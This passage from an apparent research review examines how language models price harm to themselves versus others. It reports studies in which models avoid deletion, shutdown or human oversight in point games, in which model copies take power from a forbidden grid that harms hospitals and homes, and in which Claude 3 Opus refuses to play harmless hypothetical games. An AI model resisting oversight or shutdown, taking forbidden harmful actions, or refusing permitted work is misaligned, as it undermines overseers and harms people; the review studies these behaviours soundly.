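The country differences may also complicate comparisons between models and people. In DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the price of an hour closely followed average income in the user's country. The 2025 pain prompt didn't mention a country, so each model may have assumed its own typical user. To compare a model with British deciders, an experimenter should at least say that the user is British and make the offers in pounds. It may also help to describe the user's finances. Reusens and colleagues found that models, including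 the fairly recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, put higher prices on hotel features when told that the user's company would pay, and lower prices when told that the user was a student on a tight budget.

Models that reason before they answer may give steadier prices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. The order of the options and the framing of outcomes as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models but did affect conversational ones, which were also slightly more human-like. A reasoning model might therefore give the same price for pain in French and English, and round sums might not affect its answers. But a model unaffected by framing would also fail to reproduce the difference people show between earning money and avoiding a loss in the shock task.

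Newer models can also give a different price when the question takes another form. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In its example, a business can pursue a lead with an 80 percent chance of a $300 job or one with a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends pursuing the first, but when asked in a separate session what each lead should sell for, it puts a higher price on the second. Similarly, a model that accepts €5 for a user's shock might name €50 if asked how much the user should request. The models in *Cash or Comfort?* accepted or refused an offer, whereas those in the longer formats of TPvG had to name a sum, so their answers could differ even for the same shock to the same person.

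## What can harm to self mean for a language model?

A language model has no body to shock and no obvious use for money, so an experimenter who wants to measure a self-other asymmetry must decide what counts as harm to the model. Researchers have used three quite different stand-ins.

The self can be a character the model plays. In TPvG, the prompt casts the model as a human participant, so the self who might get hurt has a wrist and a pain threshold. This allows the closest match to the human experiment, because the experimenter only has to change who gets the shocks. But the result is the price the character puts on pain. A model that plays a miser well will hurt strangers for very little money, and it may behave differently when it isn't playing a miser.

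With stipulated pain, the prompt addresses the model itself instead of a character. But developers have trained many chat models to deny having feelings. A model that treats its own pain as impossible should accept any number of shocks to itself for a penny, while still requiring more money to shock a stranger. It would look extremely hyperaltruistic, but only because of a belief about who can feel pain.

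The remaining option is to define harm to self as an event that could really happen to an AI system, such as deletion or a loss of computing power. This does not require a body, but it is hard to find an equivalent harm for the stranger, and nobody knows whether such events matter to a model.

| Stand-in for the self | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| A human character | Whether the model makes human-like choices when the shocks and money are the same for self and stranger | Whether the model would protect itself |
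| The model, with stipulated pain | Whether a description of pain changes its choices, and whether worse pain changes them more | Whether it minds being in pain, since no pain occurs |
| The model, facing deletion or a similar event | Whether it gives something up to avoid a threat that makes sense for an AI | How that threat compares with a shock to a stranger |

The model's "own" money is just as doubtful, since the model can't spend £10 and the sum exists only in the prompt. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that offered money made models report more motivation before a task, but they performed slightly worse.

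For the asymmetry, this matters less than one might expect. Let $h$ be how much the chooser minds one shock and $v$ how much they value £1, so that the price of a shock is $h/v$. The ratio of the stranger's price to the chooser's own is then

$$\frac{h_{other}/v}{h_{self}/v}=\frac{h_{other}}{h_{self}}$$

The value of money cancels out of the ratio, so a model that cares very little about money could still show a meaningful one. But it has to care a little, or it will refuse every offer and produce a floor effect. The money also has to be worth the same whoever gets hurt. That may not be true even of people, who seem to find money less appealing when it comes from a stranger's pain.

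### Points against stipulated pain

Most experiments on harm to the model itself build on the game from Keeling and colleagues. The model is told to get as many points as possible, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", which the prompt either rates from 1 to 10 or describes in one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs.

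A model that avoids the pain loses one point, because the best painless choice is 2. The usual procedure, as in *Cash or Comfort?*, varies the money and keeps the pain the same. This game does the reverse, varying the pain while the loss stays at one point. Fitting the same S-shaped curve therefore gives an indifference point in units of pain, the level at which the model picks 3 half the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra level of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06, so one level above the indifference point it would pick 3 6 percent of the time. GPT-4o's factor was 0.2, which gives 17 percent.

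| Model | Pain rated from 1 to 10 | Pain described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched from points to avoiding pain | Switched |
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched, but went back to the points for "excruciating" pain |
| GPT-4o | Switched | Took the points less often as pain rose, with no clear switch |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Took the points less often as pain rose, with no clear switch | Always took the points |
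| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at levels 1 and 2, always from 3 upwards | Always avoided pain |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always avoided pain | Avoided pain or refused to play |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Always avoided pain | Always avoided pain |

The ninth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, often picked 1 even though 2 gives more points and is no more painful, so it may not have understood the game.

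The points can't be exchanged for anything, and the only reason to pursue them is that the user asked for as many as possible. So although the models that switched behaved rather like people weighing money against pain, the indifference point may show how much stipulated pain it takes to make a model disobey. Keeling and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness favours the points and training for harmlessness favours the painless option.

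Claude 3 Opus's refusals support this suspicion. It refused to play in more than three quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, and in one reply it wrote that it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. In a version of the experiment where picking 2 brought pleasure, it refused to play in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, and some of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. A model protecting its own comfort would have no reason to refuse pleasure. It seems more likely that intense feelings of either kind resembled the dangerous content its developer had trained it to avoid.

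Keeling and colleagues add that a model could distinguish between mild and severe pain even if it always avoids both. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* examined the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, which almost never picked the painful option. The level of pain was easy to read from that activity, even though it made almost no difference to the model's choice. This is weak evidence on its own, because the prompt also stated the level and the researchers tested their readings on the same prompts they had used to fit them. When the researchers pushed the activity along the direction that separates pain from pleasure, the model's preference between 2 and 3 changed. This is stronger evidence, and it shows that Gemma does use this information when it chooses.

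### Deletion, shutdown and other threats to an AI

A model might avoid pain in this game only because the word "pain" usually goes with avoidance. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) therefore kept the game but replaced the pain with things that could happen to an AI. In five versions, picking 3 led to less computing power, a loss of capabilities, a shutdown, a period of human oversight or a risk of deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. Each outcome had eleven levels, starting at zero, where nothing would happen.

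With eight models and six outcomes, there were 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the level made a statistically significant difference to the model's choices. The researchers then sorted the combinations by the size and regularity of the change:

| Pattern | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large and smooth change | 1 | 2.1% |
| Change at a threshold | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak trade-off | 17 | 35.4% |
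| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

The paper's introduction reports meaningful preferences in only 8.3 percent of combinations, but that figure counts just the four threshold cases. Adding the one smooth case brings the total to five, or 10.4 percent, which is the figure in the abstract.

Either figure makes the models look less sensitive than they were. A model qualified for the top two groups only if its choices never moved in the wrong direction from one level to the next. With 50 runs per level, the measured rate will typically differ by about 7 points from a true rate of 50 percent, so a model could easily fail this test by chance. GPT-4o's choices about losing capabilities shifted by 90 percentage points across the levels, but the paper classes this as a weak trade-off because the change was uneven.

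One of the four threshold cases, Claude Opus 4.1, is a floor effect. The model took the extra point when the risk of deletion was zero and never took it when there was any risk, so it has a "threshold" only because the experiment included a level with no risk. We can't tell how many points, if any, would have led it to accept a small risk of deletion, because the game never offered more than one extra point.

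Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every risk up to level 4 and refused from level 5. Level 10 means certain deletion, so level 4 amounts to a 40 percent chance of being deleted, which the model accepted for one point in a game without prizes. That choice is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive. The model may have treated the risk as a number in a puzzle and the middle of the scale as a natural place to stop.

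The one smooth case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to losing capabilities, has a different flaw. The scale in that prompt ran from "no shutdown time" to the longest shutdown imaginable, wording that seems to have come from the shutdown prompt. So we don't know which of the two threats the model was responding to.

Mikaelson and colleagues also considered an *instrumental* motive, meaning that a model might avoid deletion only because a deleted model can't score more points. They told the models in the prompt that this was the final round. If only future points mattered, the threats should have had much less effect. But Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the extra point less often than before. GPT-4o became less willing to accept human oversight, which had never threatened its score.

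The researchers found some support for the instrumental motive in GPT-5, whose response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But the slope of the fitted curve only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used a fifth as many runs. With so few runs, even an unchanged slope would probably not have been significant (p of about 0.06). The test therefore gives little reason to think that any of these models was preserving its capabilities for later rounds. It also can't rule out motives from outside the game, such as staying available to help other users.

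Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out the threats. A model could more realistically be deleted than given a painful shock, but in this experiment deletion was just as hypothetical.

### Survival at other people's expense

Unlike these games, which involve no one else, *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) set a model's survival against harm to people. Four copies of the same model shared a simulated world for 13 turns. Each copy used one unit of power per turn and dropped out for good if it ran out. The copies could take power from a shared battery or draw ten units at a time from a forbidden grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it would directly harm people.

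Of the eleven models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never used the grid, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B used it often. Scarcity made some models use it more. The four copies of Qwen2.5-72B together used the grid 19.7 times per simulation when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce.

Self-preservation can't explain most of this. With plenty of power, every copy could survive all 13 turns without taking anything. Even copies that started with nothing needed only two visits each, or eight in total. Qwen2.5-72B may have treated power as something to collect, like points.

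The well-behaved models are also hard to interpret. They survived less than half the time, though they could all have survived by sharing the battery equally, so their deaths may not have been self-sacrifice. Mohammadi and Yavari attribute the deaths to poor planning and a lack of cooperation. The prompt also called the grid forbidden and a major ethical violation, so a model could avoid it by following a rule, without weighing its survival against the harm.

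The experiment can't show how much power a copy would trade for how much harm, because each visit to the grid brought the same ten units and did the same unspecified harm. It also can't show whether models treat harm to themselves differently from harm to others, which would require a second version where using the grid harmed the copy that used it. The self here is also closer to a role, despite the talk of survival, because a copy that runs out of power leaves the simulation and nothing happens to the model.

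### Does harm to the model look different from the inside?

*The Pain Axis* studied harm to self through models' internal activity. The researchers gave 25 open models sentences about pain and comparison sentences about fear, other unpleasant emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral topics. They subtracted the average activity for the comparison sentences from the average for the pain sentences to get a direction to represent pain. They then measured how far each model's activity lay along this direction in 420 short conversations.

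| Type of conversation | Average position on the pain direction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The user insults, rejects, threatens or manipulates the model | +0.43 |
| Neutral conversation | −0.35 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 |

Harm aimed at the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models. Fear and negative emotion, measured in the same way, showed the reverse. This appears to be a difference between self and other that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

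However, the two kinds of conversation also differ in content. One contains hostility towards the model, while the other involves a user who is grieving, ill or in crisis. To separate the target from the content, the researchers rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot"). This cut the score's rise above neutral conversation by about half. So the score depends on the target, and probably also on the hostile wording.

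A prompt about electric shocks might also barely affect the direction, which seems to measure something closer to humiliation than to physical pain. Of the 21 categories of conversation, those in which the user had a migraine or a broken arm scored lowest, below factual questions. Gaslighting, where the user tries to make the model doubt what it knows, scored highest.

It also isn't clear whose pain the direction represents. The researchers swapped the roles so that the assistant did the insulting, and measured the direction just before the user replied. The difference remained, as it did when they gave the model other identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. These results suggest that the direction represents the pain of whoever is about to speak, though the researchers don't regard them as conclusive, partly because the models may not have fully adopted their new identities.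 If so, a prompt that makes the model play a participant receiving shocks may have much the same effect inside the network as one that threatens the model itself.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), a later paper, found more mixed results. The direction responded to harm aimed at the model in some early and middle processing layers, but results from late layers contradicted this. Ferrara mainly tested whether models can report the pain state when a researcher artificially adds it to their activity. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier could detect the state from the model's activity almost perfectly. So an experimenter can't find out whether this state is present by asking the model if something hurts.

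*The Pain Axis* also gave models choices between two buttons. Without any artificial change to their activity, the two larger Qwen models chose a harmful button between 0 and 5 percent of the time. When the other button did nothing, the 32B model deleted the user's photos in none of the trials and its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) in 5 percent. These figures show only that the model usually avoids both harms when it gives up nothing by doing so. In another comparison, the same model chose to help the user 65 percent of the time, even though this reduced its own access to tools. This is closer to a real trade between self and other, although it involves a benefit to the user rather than a harm. The researchers had trained the models to stop denying that they have feelings, so the ordinary versions may choose differently.

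When the researchers strengthened the pain direction, the models chose harmful buttons much more often, including the one that deleted their own weights. They didn't seem to seek relief the way a person or animal in pain often would.

### Feelings, preferences or text about pain?

One main interpretation of these results is that a model's choices are evidence of *valenced* states, which feel good or bad, or at least of stable preferences about what happens to it. The other is that the model is continuing a text in which pain and deletion are things to avoid.

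The case for valenced states is based partly on research on animals. An animal that tolerates uncomfortable temperatures for better food, but only within limits, seems to weigh the two on a common scale. In people, pleasure and pain provide such a scale, so similar behaviour in an animal is some evidence that it has feelings too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up a point only when the pain was bad enough, which looks like the same kind of behaviour.

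Keeling and colleagues think the inference is much weaker for language models. Animals share an evolutionary history with us, and often parts of a nervous system, whereas models have learned from vast numbers of descriptions of people avoiding pain. The researchers conclude that their results make it worth investigating whether these models have feelings, but don't establish a realistic possibility that they do. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, whose article the researchers cite, are more certain, arguing that sensations such as pain come from physiological states that language models don't have.

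The experiment on Gemma doesn't settle the difficult part of the dispute, which is whether a model's representation of pain motivates the model or only helps it predict what pain would motivate someone to do. Changing the internal activity should change the choice in either case, because to imitate people well, a model would need some internal measure of how bad a pain is, and that measure would have to influence its answers. The result does count against the cruder explanation that the model just reacts to certain words and its internal states play no part.

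A model could reliably avoid deletion without feeling anything, so whether it has stable preferences is a separate question. The evidence that models have them is patchy. Claude Opus 4.1 refused any risk of deletion but was not sensitive to how long a shutdown lasted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, accepted a 40 percent risk. Keeling and colleagues warn against reading too much into such inconsistency, since a model may have several partial representations of pain that different prompts bring out. This is a fair defence of the idea that a model represents pain, but it doesn't support the claim that the model has one settled preference.

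At present, the view that these choices are text about pain explains the behaviour with fewer assumptions. It accounts for why the models refuse intense pleasure and why they risk deletion for a single point. This doesn't show that models lack feelings, because a model could have feelings unrelated to the pain in a prompt, and a game with stipulated pain would not detect them.

### What follows for the asymmetry either way

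Suppose a model accepts shocks to itself for 40p each and shocks to a stranger for 60p each, in otherwise identical prompts. The price for the stranger is one and a half times the price for itself, whether or not the model feels anything. But how we should describe this difference depends on whether the model can suffer. If it can, it may be taking on pain to spare someone else. Otherwise, nobody is making a sacrifice, and "hyperaltruism" is only a name for the pattern in its answers.

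The ratio also depends on what stands in for the model's self. The same model might charge 40p a shock when it plays a participant, accept 1p when the prompt stipulates that the model itself feels the pain, and refuse any sum that comes with a risk of deletion. If it charged 60p a shock to a stranger, the ratio would be 1.5 in the first case, 60 in the second and undefined in the third. An experimenter who reported only one of these results as "the model's asymmetry" would be making a claim about what the model's self is.

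On either view, a model can have a high ratio and still hurt the stranger for very little money. A model that accepts its own shocks for a penny and a stranger's for 10p has a ratio of ten.

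## Would matching human prices show that a model weighs harm as people do?

Suppose a language model required 30p to take a shock itself and 50p to give one to a stranger, the human averages from 2014. It might have reached those prices by weighing pain against money, or it might have picked them up in training, since the University of Oxford and PsyPost both published them online. Haas, May and colleagues (2026) call this the *facsimile problem* in their *Nature* paper, which distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model's answers may mirror patterns in its training data, so it can sound ethical without any ethical reasoning, as Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains.

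Whether a model weighs harm or has only memorised human prices matters most when conditions change. A model that weighs harm should also have sensible prices for a burn or a night without sleep, but we can't predict what a model would charge for those if it has only memorised 30p and 50p. The UAB Reporter quotes the paper's argument that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale.

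Memorised findings are one rival explanation for a human-like price. Training against harmful answers, or a simple habit such as answering "no", could also produce such a price or prevent one.

### Repeating what people did

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human behaviour described in a prompt. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are not evidence that people like one currency more, because anyone who valued the two equally would also take the larger amount. GPT-4o still concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices.

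The next experiment measured loss aversion, one of the parameters in the shock model. The models could accept or reject coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. If a model accepted a possible loss of $4 but not one of $5, its loss aversion was between 6/5 and 6/4, so Yechiam and Tarabeih used the midpoint, 1.35. Before choosing, each model read an invented report of how people had responded to the same coin tosses. Qwen's average loss aversion was 1.74 when the people in the report were loss averse and about 0.93 when they were keen to gamble. The size of the reported sample, 10,583 people or 43, made almost no difference, although a careful reader would give the smaller sample less weight.

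In another test, the models read the abstract of a real paper on loss aversion. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported an average of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's stayed between 1.05 and 1.17. These figures overstate spontaneous copying because the models were told to answer using only the information provided, which is close to asking them to imitate it. The experiment with the invented reports did not include this instruction, so it is better evidence of whether models copy spontaneously.

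A model that reads about the 2014 experiment in its prompt might therefore shift its prices towards the published ones. Models have probably also read about the shock task in training, but that doesn't mean they will repeat its result. Loss aversion is far better known than hyperaltruism, and the usual estimate is that losses count about twice as much as gains. Without being shown any abstract, GPT-4o gave losses only 9 percent more weight, which suggests that it wasn't simply repeating the famous finding. The models in TPvG also mostly failed to reproduce the published pattern.

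A model that imitates people can also get the direction of a preference right but its size wrong. MINT Lab's research review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a test of 52 models on the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas, in which GPT-4 tended to exaggerate human preferences. Where a feature of the victims changed people's choices by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, it changed GPT-4's by more than 0.9. In the shock task, about two in three people probably charge more to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. A model that had learned only what most people do might charge more for the stranger in every run.

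### Training against harm

Developers train chat models to avoid harmful answers, which could make a model set a high price on a stranger's pain or refuse to name one. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas in which every option did some harm. When not told what to prioritize, nine of the ten behaved most like someone who avoids directly harming a person even when more people suffer as a result.

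The researchers also gave the models sets of priorities to follow. One set put reducing the total harm to people first, which made killing one person to save five the right choice. All ten models complied in more than 90 percent of runs when this meant pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, but nine of them did nothing in more than half of the runs when it meant pushing someone off a footbridge. Hardly any complied when they had to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs, although the numbers of lives were the same.

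Singh and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but they didn't compare models before and after it. The pattern could also come from imitation, since people object more to pushing someone than to pulling a lever, and many of the texts that models learn from discuss exactly these cases. Both causes could contribute. Comparing versions of a model with and without the fine-tuning that turns it into a chatbot would be a better test. Cheung and colleagues did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), which Singh and colleagues cite, and traced a related bias towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas to that fine-tuning.

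The main risk in interpreting a model's price for harm is that the model may be following a rule instead of weighing the harm against the money. The models in CORDA followed rules such as "do not directly harm a person" fairly reliably, but differed much more in how well they minimised the number of people harmed, which, like setting a price, requires comparing amounts. A model with a rule against hurting strangers could therefore look extremely hyperaltruistic even if it never compares a stranger's pain with its own.

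How an experimenter records refusals to answer can also change the measured price. CORDA treated a refusal as a decision to do nothing, and one model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19 percent of all prompts. Suppose a model's price is 40p a shock, and each extra 10p multiplies the odds of accepting by about 2.7. If it also refuses to answer 19 percent of the time, and those refusals count as rejected offers, its price will appear to be about 45p. If it refuses more than half the time, its acceptance rate can never reach 50 percent, which produces a floor effect.

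### Habits of inaction and of saying "no"

Cheung and colleagues found that language models had a stronger bias towards inaction, known as *omission bias*, than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not. A model could therefore give opposite advice depending on whether the question was about acting or not acting.

The two habits would distort a shock experiment in different ways. When the task has a default, a language model with an omission bias would tend to keep it, demanding more money to add shocks and giving up less to remove them. In the statistical model fitted to its choices, this would appear as loss aversion, and the average of the two prices might look quite normal.

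A habit of saying "no" matters more when the prompt offers money for a shock and asks for a yes or a no, as in *Cash or Comfort?*. Suppose the same model, with a price of 40p, has a habit that lowers the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 7.4, as much as a 20p change in the offer does in this example. If the question is "Do you accept?", the model will have a 50 percent chance of taking the shock only at 60p. If the question is "Do you refuse?", where "no" means taking the shock, it will have that chance at 20p. Averaging the two gives 40p, but an experimenter who asked only the first question would report a price 50 percent too high.

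### The same behaviour from different parameters

Even if a model matches human prices exactly, it may reach its choices differently. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people on a gambling task. On each of 90 trials, they chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. GPT-4.1, the newest of the four models, gambled about as often as people did (p = 0.95), which made it the most human-like on that measure alone.

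But when the researchers fitted a choice model similar to the one for the shock task, they found that GPT-4.1 was less loss averse than people and much more consistent. GPT-4 was closer to people on both parameters but gambled less often. GPT-4.1 matched people's gambling rate through a different combination of tendencies, so the match might disappear with a different set of gambles. A model could also match the human price of harm through a different combination of tendencies.

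Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found weak loss aversion in a wider range of models. Their estimates for nine chat models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally. They cite human figures of 2.25 and 1.96.

This apparent mismatch may not hold for the shock task, because the 2014 averages correspond to a loss aversion of only about 1.2, well inside the models' range. The human figure for gambles is also in dispute. A reanalysis of the data behind the 1.96, co-written by Yechiam, found just 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size. It was one of the papers that Yechiam and Tarabeih showed to their models.

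Loss aversion affects which prices one should compare. Suppose that a person and a model would both charge 40p a shock without it. If the person has a loss aversion of 2, they will demand 80p to add a shock, while the price set by a model with no loss aversion will stay at 40p. An experimenter who only asked about adding shocks might conclude that the model gives less weight to pain than people do, even though the person and the model differ only in how much weight they give to departures from the default.

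A clearer difference is that people choose much less consistently than the models. Five of Marks and Vollberg's nine models took the gamble on at least 94 percent of trials when it was worth more on average than the sure option, and on at most 10 percent when it was worth less. In a second task about trading shares, the two models they tested picked the better option at least 99 percent of the time in most conditions. Even if their prices match, a model that always refuses 39p and always accepts 41p behaves differently from a person who wavers between 20p and 60p, though raising the model's temperature would narrow the difference.

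Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each gain or loss would feel. When the models rated one outcome at a time, they mostly rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the very top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money, and the gap between gains and losses disappeared or reversed. The ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the amounts of money did. So asking a model how bad a shock would feel is unlikely to reveal the price it puts on that shock.

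### Norms without much regard to cost

People sometimes pay to uphold a norm, and how they respond to the cost reveals a price. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer who has 10 points can wipe out the divider's earnings at a cost of 0 to 9 points. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

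People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished far more often overall. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high for worse splits. They were also generally less sensitive to cost, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was more expensive. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did.

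A model that treated pain this way would have no single price per shock. If it gave up £1 to spare a stranger pain, however many shocks were involved, it would pay £1 a shock to prevent one shock but only 5p a shock to prevent twenty. At two or three shocks, its price would be close to the human average of 40p. Whether the model looked human would depend on which offers the experimenter chose.

All four models were already old when the paper appeared. The researchers also had the models report their emotions during the task. Reporting emotions made both people and models punish more, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. Some of the gap may come from this request, though it can't account for all of the near-automatic punishment of slightly unfair splits.

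### Do measured values predict what a model does?

In the shock task, the choice is explicitly about pain. During ordinary work, harm may be a side effect. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a farm game to measure whether models will give up fuel to avoid such harm. The model drives a tractor and has to harvest as much corn as possible. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or take a detour. A detour usually uses 2 extra units of fuel, but about a fifth of detours use none.

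The prompt said that the team's score depended on its harvest, its teamwork and its morality. It didn't define morality or mention animals as part of the score. With this prompt, the nine models drove over between 0.4 and 98.8 percent of the animals they met. They almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. The researchers then removed morality from the list and changed little else.

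| Model | Animals driven over when the score includes morality | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 percent of the animals with the morality briefing, but there is no comparable figure without it. Terra went from sparing nearly every animal to sparing none when the briefing changed. A price measured under the first briefing would not have helped predict Terra's behaviour under the second.

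The original briefing also included a section of four points on how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. Removing that section cut Sonnet 5's rate to about 3 percent and Gemini's to about 4 percent. To test whether length explained the drop, Brazilek and colleagues added irrelevant text to the shortened prompt, which made no significant difference to Gemini's rate. They suggest that the driving instructions make the model answer as a machine operator and not as a moral agent, but they acknowledge that their tests don't establish why the section has this effect.

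The team also varied how much fuel the detour used. Sonnet 5 killed 17 percent of the animals when the detour used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 percent when it used 8. The researchers summarise this response as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the share of animals killed when the detour uses 1 percent more fuel. Sonnet 5's was about 0.5, so quadrupling the fuel roughly doubles the share killed. The response to fuel use was statistically significant in four of the six models they analysed.

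However, elasticity doesn't measure the price a model puts on harm. Terra's elasticity was above 1, the highest of the six, because its kill rate was so low that a few more deaths were a large percentage increase. It still spared about 95 percent of the animals at the highest cost. Neither Terra nor Sonnet 5 reached a 50 percent kill rate, so we know only that their price for an animal's life was above 8 units of fuel under that briefing. We also don't know what the fuel was worth to them, since no tractor ever ran out.

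HarvestBench also gives some reason to doubt that what a model expresses about animals predicts how it treats them. Four of the models had taken an earlier test of whether a travel assistant, without being told to, avoids trips that harm animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on that test and worst in the farm game. Earlier research had found that models tend to justify harm to farmed animals but not to other animals. In the game, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps because farm animals are worth money. The two studies didn't group the animals in quite the same way, so the reversal is only suggestive.

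### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A model's preferences may also predict its choices without influencing anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first used the same method as *Utility Engineering*, asking seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another. They calculated how much each model valued each outcome from its choices, and these values correctly predicted 94 percent of further choices on average.

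The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote half of its entries for an outcome it valued highly and half for one it valued little. Other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

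The entry with the more valued outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Consequences did matter when winning would fund something harmful, as those entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated consequence.

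A model's price of harm could likewise be unconnected to its other behaviour. The model might reliably turn down £5 to spare a stranger ten shocks, yet take no extra care over a task that would spare the stranger the same ten shocks. The pattern in its choices would still be real, and an assistant that made such choices would have real effects. But when a person turns down the money, we usually assume that they care about the stranger and would help in other ways, although the evidence for this is mixed.

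The result doesn't show that the models' choices are meaningless. A translator may prefer one client's charity to another's and still translate equally well for both. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, although their response to harmful causes shows that they didn't ignore it. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, and the valued outcomes were mostly lives saved and policies, not relief from pain.

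### People follow wording and norms too

Much of this evidence would count against people too. The Peking students' gap between self and stranger depended on whether they were earning money or avoiding a loss, and the Cambridge participants kept far more money in the real version than in the short scenario. Singh and colleagues point out that people, like the models in their study, judge the same outcome differently depending on how directly someone causes it. People also rate things more evenly when they can compare them, which parallels the ratings in Marks and Vollberg's experiment.

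Learning its values from others doesn't count against a model either. Most people who won't hurt a stranger for money learned as children that it is wrong. If training gave a model a stable tendency to give up more money as the pain gets worse, it would be odd to dismiss that tendency because we know where it came from.

Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't by itself show that a model fails to weigh harm. Checking whether people respond to the same change is more informative. Both people and models answer differently depending on whether they have to push someone or pull a lever. A tendency to answer "no" regardless of the question is a clearer sign that a model differs from people, because people in the same experiment didn't show it.

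The large effects in HarvestBench are hard to judge on this test, because no people played the game. Many human players might also drive over a pig on a screen without hesitating if they were told only to bring in the harvest. One reply from DeepSeek V3.1 contained a similar argument, that hitting an animal was acceptable in a game. But a player who spares nearly every animal when morality is part of the score, and kills every one when it isn't, seems to be responding mainly to the score. If people did the same, the models' behaviour would be human-like, but not in a way that anyone would want from an assistant.

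### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Since each explanation can produce the same price, an experimenter has to change something that affects them differently.

| Change to the experiment | The model repeats a finding | It follows a rule against harm | It tends to say "no" | It weighs harm against money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an invented report that people charge £3 a shock | Price moves towards £3 | Still refuses | Little change | Little change, especially if the report covers few people |
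| Ask whether to refuse the offer instead of whether to accept it | Same price | Still refuses | Lower price | Same price |
| Replace shocks with an unfamiliar harm of varying severity | Prices have no clear pattern | Refuses at every level | Requires extra money at every level | Price rises with severity |
| Raise the payment a lot | Accepts above the published price | Still refuses | Accepts eventually | Accepts eventually |

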